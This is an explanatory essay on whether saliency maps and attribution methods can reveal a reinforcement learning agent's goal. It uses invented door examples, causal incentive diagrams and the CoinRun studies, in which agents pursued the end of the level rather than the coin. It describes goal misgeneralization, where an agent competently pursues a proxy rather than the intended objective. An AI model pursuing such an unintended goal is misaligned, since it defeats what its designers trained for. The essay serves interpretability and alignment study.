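# Why attention to a feature does not show that an agent's goal is attached to it

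## What does it mean for an agent to attend to a feature, and to have it as a goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game or a maze. After training, the agent's decisions depend on features of that environment. A feature is any aspect of the environment that could affect what the agent does, such as a coin, a wall, a colour or a position. Researchers have tools that detect this dependence, but an agent can depend on a feature without pursuing it. A driver's steering, for example, depends on an oncoming lorry at least as closely as on the destination, but the driver is not trying to reach the lorry. Likewise, finding that an agent's decisions depend on a coin does not show that the agent wants the coin. Dependence and pursuit are easy to confuse because researchers in the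 field use both "attention" and "goal" in more than one sense.

### How an agent learns to act

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple maze task. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of a small maze, and chooses an action: up, down, left or right. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Reaching a particular object, say a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the object. An agent that reaches the cross on its fifth step therefore gets a total reward of 0.6, and one that never reaches it gets −20.

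The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or more often into probabilities of actions; the usual notation is $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. What training pushes up is the return, the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 so that distant rewards count for less:

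$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent keeps following policy $\pi$. The agent has to learn an estimate of this function from experience. Many training methods learn the policy and the value estimate together, including A3C, one of the standard algorithms that Saulières (2026) describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The part that chooses actions is called the actor, and the part that estimates value is called the critic. During training, the critic's estimate serves as a baseline. An action becomes more probable if it turned out better than the estimate and less probable if it turned out worse.

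Actor and critic often share most of one network. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents whose final layer had one output for each possible move, used to compute the action probabilities, and one more for the value estimate. Even so, the regions of the screen that most affected the actor were generally very different from those that most affected the critic. A claim that "the agent" attends to something should therefore specify whether it concerns the actor or the critic.

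### Three things called attention

The most common meaning of attention is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when part of the input is altered. A saliency map shows this sensitivity as a heat map laid over the whole game screen. Researchers readily call what the map shows attention, even though making one requires no special component inside the network. For instance, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps to study "attention patterns" in agents.

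Attention weights are something else, a component that designers build into an architecture. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, gave an Atari agent such a component. One network turns the screen into a grid of locations and computes two vectors for each location $(i,j)$, a key $k_{ij}$ and a content vector $v_{ij}$. (The standard name for the latter is "value", with no connection to the value function.) A second network, which carries a memory of earlier frames, produces a query vector $q$. The component compares the query with every key, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and returns a weighted sum of the contents:

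$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot k_{i'j'})}, \qquad a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, v_{ij}$$

The later layers receive only the summary $a$ from the current screen, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. In most games the large weights fell on the player's figure, enemies, power-ups and the score display. Mott and colleagues also pasted an extra fish into the picture in the submarine game Seaquest, at a moment and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired, and when the fish did not disappear it turned back and fired again. This is decent evidence that the weights were connected to the actions, though Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

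Researchers disagree about how closely attention weights track sensitivity, though the debate is mostly about language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights frequently did not correlate with gradient-based measures of which inputs mattered, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods for finding out which inputs mattered, since they are designed for that purpose. These papers don't settle how useful attention weights are in a game-playing agent, but attention weight and sensitivity are clearly distinct, because a weight multiplies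 a content vector and the later layers may make little use of what that vector contains.

In the remaining sense, an agent attends to a feature if its network's internal activations carry information about that feature. To test for this, a researcher records the activations and trains a probe, often a simple classifier, to predict the coin's position from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information. Saulières describes a less targeted method, in which Zahavy and colleagues (2016) projected the activations of an Atari-playing network onto a map, looked for clusters, and concluded that the network grouped game states in a hierarchy. But information that can be read from the activations need not affect what the agent does. The early layers of a network that processes a whole image will carry traces of the wallpaper, and a probe may recover them even if blurring the wallpaper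 changes none of the action probabilities.

An agent attends to a feature if its outputs depend on that feature, whatever method an observer uses to detect the dependence. This is the sense of "attends" that matters when someone infers "the agent wants the coin" from "the agent attends to the coin".

### Computing a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked out the gradient method for image classifiers. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that the network gives to class $c$ for image $I$. Close to one particular image $I_0$ the score behaves almost like a linear function of the pixels, and the slope for each pixel is the derivative of the score. The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the size of that slope, taking the largest over the colour channels $k$:

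$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. For a reinforcement learning agent, an action's score or the critic's estimate replaces the class score.

Greydanus and colleagues objected that a gradient can point to changes with no physical meaning, images that no game would display. Their perturbation method removes information from one spot instead. It mixes the frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy $A(I_t)$, using a mask $M(i,j)$ that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades out around it:

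$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

(The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication.) In the table-tennis game Pong, a blur centred on the ball leaves the policy less certain of where the ball is. The saliency of the spot is then half the squared distance between the actor's outputs before and after the blur, where $\pi_u$ denotes the raw scores that the network turns into action probabilities, $I_{1:t}$ the frames up to now, and $I'_{1:t}$ the same frames with the latest one blurred:

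$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Replacing $\pi_u$ with the value estimate $V^{\pi}$ gives a separate map for the critic. Repeating the blur across the screen completes each map. Greydanus and colleagues sampled every fifth pixel to save computation.

Both formulas discard the direction of the change in output, one by taking an absolute value and the other by squaring. A bright patch therefore shows that altering that part of the image would change the output, but not whether the agent would become more or less inclined to approach what is there. Mott and colleagues also point out that a map of the things on the screen cannot reveal a decision that depends on the absence of something, such as a ghost in a corridor.

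### Goals and rewards

A goal here means an outcome that an agent competently steers towards across varied circumstances, including ones that training did not contain. Textbook accounts, including the one Saulières gives, state that the agent's goal is to maximize its return, which is a fine description of the training problem but does not settle what the trained policy steers towards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward that the agent appears to optimize.

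The word "competently" excludes agents that simply fail in a new setting. Variation matters because an agent could reach a coin once while pursuing almost any aim. But varying the circumstances helps an observer identify the aim only if different aims then call for different moves. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese, where seeking cheese and wandering at random look the same.

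The reward does not determine the agent's goal, because it shapes the policy only through the situations that came up in training. Suppose the red cross always sits in the top right corner. A policy that heads for crosses and a policy that heads for the corner then collect identical rewards, so the reward favours neither. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls the corner a proxy goal, one that rewards similar behaviour to the intended goal in training but not in new environments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues showed this happening in practice, most famously in the game CoinRun, and they expect agents to pursue a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended objective.

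Brown and Young's mazes show that a reward can determine only loosely what an agent goes for. They trained 108 agents, some to reach one kind of object and others to reach first one kind and then another. They then ran each agent through mazes with two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. One score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of pairs held back from the fitting. But the scores did not simply mirror the reward. Shape tended to count for more than colour, although the +1 for a red cross depended on its being both red and a cross. A preference for features of the first object also survived the second round of training, even where the second object did not share them, so the latest reward does not define the goal either.

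Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measurement is objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they conclude that when we attribute a goal to a system, we are only saying how well a formal model fits it. This is a real problem for such fine distinctions. It is less of a problem for coarse ones, such as whether an agent heads for crosses or for corners, because the two descriptions predict different paths and an observer can see which one the agent takes.

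### The roles a feature can play

A feature can play several roles in a decision. The table illustrates them with a cyclist riding to a bakery and with published interpretations of Atari agents. The Atari examples come from *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which collected 46 claims based on saliency maps. Only three of those claims had more direct experimental evidence, so the last column illustrates the roles but does not establish that the agents worked this way.

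| Role | What the feature does | The cyclist | A published reading of an Atari agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The agent steers to reach it | The bakery | The last pellet in Ms. Pac-Man |
| Hazard | The agent steers to avoid it | A car door opening ahead | Nearby cars in Freeway |
| Landmark or cue | It marks where or when to act | The church where she turns left | Dawn colours in Enduro, just before a new race |
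| Means | Using it brings the target closer | The bridge over the river | Ice blocks in Frostbite, which the player jumps on to build an igloo |
| Background condition | It changes which action is best | Rain, which lengthens her braking distance | The oxygen gauge in Seaquest |
| Distraction | It affects processing without helping | A street musician she turns to look at | Light beams in Beam Rider, which are visual effects only |

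The same object can be both a target and a means. An ice block is the target of the next jump, but over a longer sequence of moves it is a means to the igloo.

Greydanus and colleagues built a case in which they knew a feature's role beforehand. They added a strip of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents saw random strips. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps of the first group centred on the strip. The maps revealed a dependence that was not visible in the agents' play. But the strip was only a cue, since the agents could not reach it and gained nothing from it except information about what to do. In Frostbite, by contrast, a poorly trained agent attended to the goal location at the top of the screen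 when it should have attended to the platform it had to land on next, and Greydanus and colleagues classed the goal location as a distractor.

One claim that Atrey and colleagues collected concerns a diver in Seaquest, a game in which the player's submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. The saliency map highlighted the diver, the submarine shot at it, and the researchers who made the claim concluded that the agent had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could refute such a statement. The map established only that the diver affected the network's output. The diver's position would also affect the output of an agent that was trying to rescue divers, or of one that used divers to judge its depth. A saliency map can show that a feature plays some role in a decision, but it is an open question what further evidence would show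 which role.

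## Why can agents with different goals attend to the same feature?

Agents with different goals can attend to the same feature because it can be a target for one of them and a landmark for another. The argument against reading a goal off a saliency map can be put in three steps:

1. A saliency map reflects only how a policy's outputs vary over a set of observations, including the blurred or altered copies.
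2. Two agents with different goals can give the same outputs on all of those observations, if the things they pursue always go together there.
3. Two such agents have identical maps, so the map cannot show which of the two goals an agent has.

The claim most in need of support is that such agents are possible, and a small invented example is enough to support it.

### Three agents and a flag

An agent must choose between two closed doors. A flag marks either the left or the right door, with equal probability. A parcel is always behind the flagged door, and a pit is always behind the other. Agent A wants to stand at the flag, agent B wants the parcel, and agent C wants to avoid the pit.

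Suppose that A gets a utility of 1 for standing at the flag, B gets 1 for the parcel, and C gets −1 for falling into the pit, with 0 for anything else. The flagged door is then worth 1 to A and to B, and the other door is worth 0. To C the flagged door is worth 0 and the other −1. The difference between the doors is 1 for all three agents. If each agent turns that difference into a choice in the same slightly noisy way, each might pick the flagged door with probability 0.95. The log-odds of that choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it, are

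$$\ln \frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$$

If the flag is hidden, the parcel is equally likely to be behind either door. The difference in expected utility and the log-odds both fall to 0 for each agent, so all three choose at random. In the perturbation formula of Greydanus and colleagues, if the network's raw scores for the two doors go from +1.47 and −1.47 to 0 and 0, the saliency of the flag is half of $1.47^2 + 1.47^2$, or about 2.2, for each of A, B and C.

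A partial blur also fails to distinguish the agents. If it leaves each agent 70 per cent sure that the flag is on the left, the left door is better than the right by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for every agent, and each picks it with a probability of about 0.76. The three agents choose alike at every strength of blur, so a finer map would not distinguish them.

One might hope that a sign would help, since A and B are after something while C is avoiding something. Integrated gradients, an attribution method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, does keep the sign. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, here the same picture without the flag, and adds up the slopes of the output $F$ along the straight line between them:

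$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. If $F$ is the log-odds of the flagged door, that sum is 2.94. Only the flag's pixels differ between the two pictures, so the flag receives the whole sum in all three agents. The positive sign shows that the flag makes C more likely to choose the flagged door, but not that C chooses it because there is a pit behind the other one.

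Sundararajan and colleagues require this kind of agreement. Under their axiom of implementation invariance, two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs must receive identical attributions, however different they are inside. Gradients satisfy the axiom, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as satisfying it too. A, B and C agree on pictures of closed doors, whether the flag is visible, blurred or missing, though they are not equivalent on all pictures. Some methods break the axiom, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer. Their maps of A and B might differ. But their maps might also differ between two networks that both have the flag as their goal and merely have different weights, so a difference between the maps would not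 by itself be evidence of a difference in goals.

The example assumes a perfect link between flag and parcel. If the parcel lay behind the flagged door only 90 per cent of the time, the difference between the doors would shrink to 0.8 for B and stay at 1 for A. B would then pick the flagged door with a probability of about 0.91, and its map would be a little dimmer. But an agent that wanted the flag and chose a little more noisily would produce the same map, so an observer could not identify the goal from the brightness without already knowing how noisy the agent was.

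### Replacing the doors with glass

If the doors are replaced with glass ones, the agents can see what is behind them. If the parcel and the pit are also placed independently of the flag, two arrangements are enough to tell the three agents apart.

| Arrangement | A (flag) | B (parcel) | C (no pit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag left, parcel right, pit left | left | right | right |
| Flag left, parcel right, pit right | left | right | left |

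When the pit is on the left, A goes left while B and C go right. When the pit is on the right, A still goes left, C switches to the left, and B still goes right because, as described, it cares only about the parcel and will walk into a pit to get it. Each agent therefore makes a different pair of choices. If the agents make the choice that suits their goal 95 per cent of the time, each produces its own pair in about 90 per cent of attempts, so a few repetitions would be enough to tell them apart. An agent that favoured the left door would make the same choices as A, so a careful tester would also run the mirror-image layouts, although no finite set of tests excludes every rival goal.

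These tests work only because the agents can see that the flag and the parcel are at different doors. Suppose the tester keeps the doors closed and secretly swaps the parcel and the pit. All three agents still pick the flagged door, and B falls into the pit. An observer who looked only at where B ended up might conclude that B never wanted the parcel, when B was misinformed about where it was. Glass doors do not completely remove this problem. If B has only seen parcels up close, it may fail to recognise one through the glass, follow the flag instead, and be mistaken for A.

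### Responding to a variable and controlling it

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to state the difference between A and B in a general form. These diagrams consist of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $X$ directly affects $Y$. One variable is the agent's decision $D$, one or more are utilities $U$ that the agent maximizes, and the rest describe the environment. Arrows into $D$ mark what the agent observes before it decides.

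A policy responds to a variable $X$ if setting $X$ to some other value would change the decision in at least one circumstance. That is, $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the chance factors, where $D_x$ is the decision after $X$ is set to $x$. There is a **response incentive** on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it. An observation is useless if it gives no further information about the utility the decision can affect, once the agent knows its other observations and its own decision. A diagram allows a response incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows still leads from $X$ to $D$ after the arrows into $D$ from all useless observations are deleted.

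An **instrumental control incentive** concerns what the agent uses its decision to bring about. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would result if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would give it, while everything else went as it does under the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, this makes a difference to expected utility for some $d$, given what the agent has observed (written $\mathbf{pa}^D$):

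$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

The diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. Side effects do not qualify, because no arrows lead from them to the utility.

In the closed-doors example, suppose that someone hangs the flag on whichever door hides the parcel. The parcel's position then affects the flag's position, which both agents observe. A's utility depends on whether A ends up standing at the flag, which is determined by A's decision and the flag's position. B's utility depends on whether B gets the parcel, which is determined by B's decision and the parcel's position. The flag's position is useful to both agents, so both have a response incentive on it. But only A has an instrumental control incentive on standing at the flag. B's is on getting the parcel. B also ends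 up standing at the flag, but that doesn't affect B's utility.

The diagram also implies that A has a response incentive on the parcel's position, although A has no interest in parcels. If someone carries the parcel to the other door, whoever hangs the flag will move the flag too, and A will follow it. But if a coin toss decides where both the flag and the parcel go, moving the parcel alone changes neither agent's decision. Two diagrams can therefore agree on every correlation, whatever the policy, and still imply different incentives, which is why Everitt and colleagues insist that the arrows should follow real causes.

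Under the two criteria, no variable can have both a response incentive and a control incentive. A response incentive needs a path from the variable to the decision, and a control incentive needs a path from the decision to the variable, so having both would make a loop. "The agent attends to the flag" refers to the flag's position before the decision, whereas "the agent wants the flag" refers to the agent's position afterwards. Using the word "flag" in both cases is probably part of why it feels natural to infer the goal from attention.

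*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the framework, illustrates the contrast with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The number of graduate students in the class affects attendance, so the lecturer should take it into account, but the decision cannot change it. The lecturer can control attendance. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system that recommends posts to get clicks can control the clicks but cannot respond to them, because they come after it has chosen the posts.

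Glass doors add an arrow to the diagram from the parcel's position to the decision. Once B can see the parcel, the flag gives it no further information about its utility, so B's response incentive on the flag disappears, while A's remains. B may still go on following the flag, because doing so reduces its utility only when the flag and parcel are separated.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the same idea into a definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because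 he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, if A and B were certain to end up beside the flag whichever door they chose, A would be indifferent between the doors, but B would still prefer the one with the parcel. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical criteria for intention are the same as those for an instrumental control incentive. They also refine the definition for agents with several reasons at once, such as someone who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but who would keep the money if giving had only one of these benefits.

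But the framework depends on strong assumptions. Both incentives are defined by what every optimal policy does, and even A, B and C are not optimal, since each picks the wrong door one time in twenty. The diagram has to show the true causal structure and contain only one decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The criteria establish which incentives are possible for a given structure but not how strong they are, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Most importantly, the utility is an input to the analysis. The framework is used to derive which variables an ideal agent would respond to, given its goal, whereas someone with a saliency map is trying to infer the goal from the responses. Writing the training reward into the diagram as the agent's utility would not help, because we don't know whether the trained agent pursues what the reward measured. Ward and colleagues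 also offer a version of their definition based on behaviour alone, but it is equivalent to the version based on the agent's own beliefs and utility only if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility.

### Goals that leave little trace on the map

An agent can also pursue something that its saliency map hardly marks. The clearest example is B when the doors are closed. B wants the parcel, but the parcel is not in the picture, so no map of the picture can highlight it. The flag, a cue that stands in for the parcel, receives all the saliency. The mapping method is working as it should. Sundararajan and colleagues require zero attribution for any input that the function does not depend on, and a spot of blank door in front of the parcel is such an input.

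The same thing can happen with a visible object if its position never varies. For example, an agent in a game might find a parcel wherever it appears on most levels, while on one level the parcel is always at the end of a straight corridor. On that level the agent can recognise the corridor and walk ahead, so the network did not have to learn to locate the parcel in the image, and blurring the parcel may have no effect. The agent's behaviour on the other levels still justifies calling the parcel its goal.

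Saturation is a more technical cause. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network with two inputs, either of which is enough to raise the output to its maximum:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

Suppose that $i_1$ is 1 when an agent sees a parcel behind the left door, $i_2$ is 1 when it hears the parcel ticking there, and $y$ is its inclination to go left. With both signals present, $y$ is 1. Removing either signal alone leaves $y$ at 1, because the other is enough. The gradient is zero for both inputs, since the output is flat at that point. Perturbation and gradient maps would therefore both miss the parcel, although it is the agent's whole reason for going left. Integrated gradients does detect the dependence. Starting from a baseline with neither signal, the output rises for the first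 half of the path and then stays flat, so each signal receives an attribution of ½. But each signal would get the same ½ if the agent were using the parcel as a landmark.

The policy's last step can similarly hide a dependence. If blurring an object lowers the log-odds of an action from 9 to 6, the probability of that action falls only from 0.9999 to 0.998. A map of the probabilities would be almost blank there, but a map of the raw scores, like the one Greydanus and colleagues computed, would show the change.

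### Is attending part of wanting?

Attention has been treated so far as at best a sign of wanting, but some philosophers would deny that the two are so separate. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that a person desires something in what he called the directed-attention sense if the thought of it keeps occurring to them in a favourable light, that is, if their attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. His example is a man who keeps looking at computer advertisements and takes the features of the new models as reasons to have one. If wanting partly consists in attending, then evidence that an agent attends to a flag might seem to be direct evidence of part of a desire for it.

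But Scanlon means attention to something as a reason in favour, which a measure of sensitivity does not record. A driver attends insistently to an oncoming lorry without seeing it in a favourable light. B is a harder case, because the flag on the left door does count in favour of choosing that door, by indicating that the parcel is there. But it counts in favour of getting the parcel, not of being near flags. To apply Scanlon's account, an observer has to know what the agent takes the feature to count in favour of, which A's and B's identical maps do not show.

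Scanlon's account also requires that the way a reason seems to a person involve at least a vague appeal to some evaluative category. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, object that a baby can want its mother to pick it up long before it has any such concept, and a cat can want things without ever having one. If the objector keeps the requirement that desire involves evaluative concepts, a small network trained on mazes very likely has no desires in Scanlon's sense, and its saliency map is not evidence of any. If the objector drops the requirement to make room for babies and cats, only attention without the favourable light remains, and A, B and C all have that.

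Copp and Sobel doubt that even attention of the full, evaluative kind is enough for desire. The man with the advertisements might insist that he has a compulsive preoccupation with computers and no wish to own one. This case seems inconclusive, because they interpret an ex-smoker's "I have no desire to smoke" as a refusal to endorse a desire he does have, and Scanlon could interpret the man's denial in the same way. Their response to a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn is more persuasive. Quinn imagined a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he sees nothing good in their being on. Scanlon holds that the urge is not a desire because it lacks the evaluative element. Copp and Sobel reply that, if the man has only a bare tendency to turn the knobs, adding the recurring thought that it would be nice to have all the radios on just gives him a second symptom. They think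 he lacks a rich enough set of dispositions, such as planning ways to get radios turned on and objecting when something stands in the way.

That view is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. In the more careful version, someone who desires a thing is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about, and turning their thoughts towards it is only an associated effect. A and B have different dispositions of this kind even while the doors are closed, and the glass doors reveal the difference. An agent's attention to a thing can still be some evidence that the agent wants it, since Copp and Sobel's sketch of a desire for coffee ice cream includes noticing when a shop has some. How strong that evidence is for trained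 agents is a statistical question that an example with three invented agents cannot answer.

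## What happened when an agent that seemed to value a coin was given a coin in a new place?

The agent, a network that played the game CoinRun, mostly ran past the coin. Researchers had found a feature inside the network that responded to coins and tended to raise the network's estimate of future reward. When other researchers moved the coin, the same network kept running to the right-hand end of the level and collected the coin only if it was in the way. The case is especially informative because researchers examined both the internals and the behaviour of a single network.

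### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, and fixed and moving obstacles in between kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Reaching the right-hand wall therefore earns nothing and does not end the level.

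A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a practically unlimited number of them and cannot succeed by memorizing a few. The layout varies, but the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" require the same behaviour during training.

In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, trained a network on the game for about 2 billion time steps using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method. The network received one 64-by-64-pixel picture at a time and had no memory of earlier ones, so the game painted two small squares in the corner of each picture to show how fast the character was moving. The trained agent failed only about one level in 200.

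Because the coin is the only source of reward, the critic's estimate has a simple meaning. If the reward counts as 1, the agent has probability $p$ of reaching the coin, and it would take $n$ more steps, then the value is roughly

$$V \approx p \times 0.999^{\,n}$$

where 0.999 is the discount factor. An agent that was certain to reach a coin 51 steps away would have a value of about 0.95, and at 20 steps the value would be about 0.98. The estimate can therefore rise either because success has become more likely or because it is closer.

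### From the coin to the value estimate

To find out which objects affected the critic's estimate, the interpretability team used integrated gradients, but started from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of the third of the network's five convolutional layers for a picture $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the computation, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. With all activations at zero as the baseline, each activation's share of the estimate is:

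$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The team described positive shares as good news, which made the critic expect the coin more confidently, and negative shares as bad news.

The layer has 32 channels at every position in the picture. The team applied non-negative matrix factorization, which summarizes many measurements as combinations of a few, to the attributions from several thousand frames. This reduced the channels to a handful of features. They labeled each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws and moving enemies. Coins usually received positive attribution and enemies negative. The team checked two of the hazard features by editing the network to ignore them, but did not check the coin feature this way.

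A mistake by the network gave some further evidence about coins. Its value estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step, although no coin had come into view. For an agent certain of success, the estimate would rise by the same amount if the coin were about 31 steps closer. The team traced the jump to a rounded, yellow-brown patch of scenery beside a wall, which the network had apparently mistaken for a coin. The error was too brief to affect what the agent did.

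The attribution does not show that the coin was the agent's goal. In every training level, a visible coin meant that the agent was close to the end and had few obstacles left, so the critic's prediction of more reward was correct whatever the actor was steering towards. The attribution also covered only the critic's output, and the actor chooses the moves.

The interpretability team pointed out a further problem, which is that the sign of an attribution can be misleading when two things always appear together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose that the estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also add 2 for the wall and ignore the coin. Training does not distinguish these critics, but they would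 react differently if the coin and the wall appeared separately:

| How the critic divides the credit | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Too much to the coin | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| All to the wall | +2 | 0 | +2 |

A positive attribution to the coin in ordinary levels rules out the last of these, but it does not show how much reward the critic would predict from a coin alone.

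### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) separated the coin from the end of the level in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization. They trained their own agents, again with PPO, on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million time steps, then ran them in new levels where the coin was at a random but reachable position. The agents sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but they often missed it and carried on to the end, avoiding obstacles on the way. Koch and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to reach the far right of the level, and suggested that training favours this because "move as far right as possible" is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

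The interpretability team had studied a different network, which had another architecture, had trained for ten times as long as these agents, and had learned on a slightly different version of the game. A sceptic could therefore suppose that the network with the coin feature did pursue coins, while the new agents had learned something cruder.

The researchers who moved the coin tested this by running the interpretability team's published network in their altered levels. Like their own agents, it ignored the coin and went to the end, unless it ran into the coin by accident. They reported this only in a footnote to an online write-up, without counts. The argument depends on this result because it shows that the same network gave positive attribution to the coin in ordinary levels and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Without the footnote, the attribution and the behaviour would come from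 different networks, and neither would bear directly on the other.

The interpretability team's lead researcher accepted the result and had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. The behaviour does not show whether "the end" means the wall or anywhere further right. A later experiment with a permeable wall addressed that question.

### Coins collected by accident

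An agent can collect many coins without trying to. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. From that figure alone, a reader might conclude that the agent wanted the coin but was not very good at getting it.

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues ran a baseline that ignored the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels. With so many levels, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the trained agent's lead of 3.63 points is not due to luck. But the baseline also made no attempt to avoid monsters and lava. An agent that avoids these hazards survives longer and so comes across more coins, and Armstrong and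 colleagues thought this could plausibly explain the whole lead. Their comparison therefore cannot show how much of the lead, if any, came from a slight attraction to coins rather than skill at surviving.

A cleaner control is to hide the coin from the same agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeating the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Across ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each, the agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not they could see the coin. Nothing else had changed, so seeing the coin made almost no difference to how often they collected it.

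In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues also compared their agent with a baseline for an agent that cannot see the coin. Their agent ran to the end without the coin slightly less often than the baseline agent would. The two comparisons are consistent with a small attraction to the coin, but not with the agent steadily trying to reach it.

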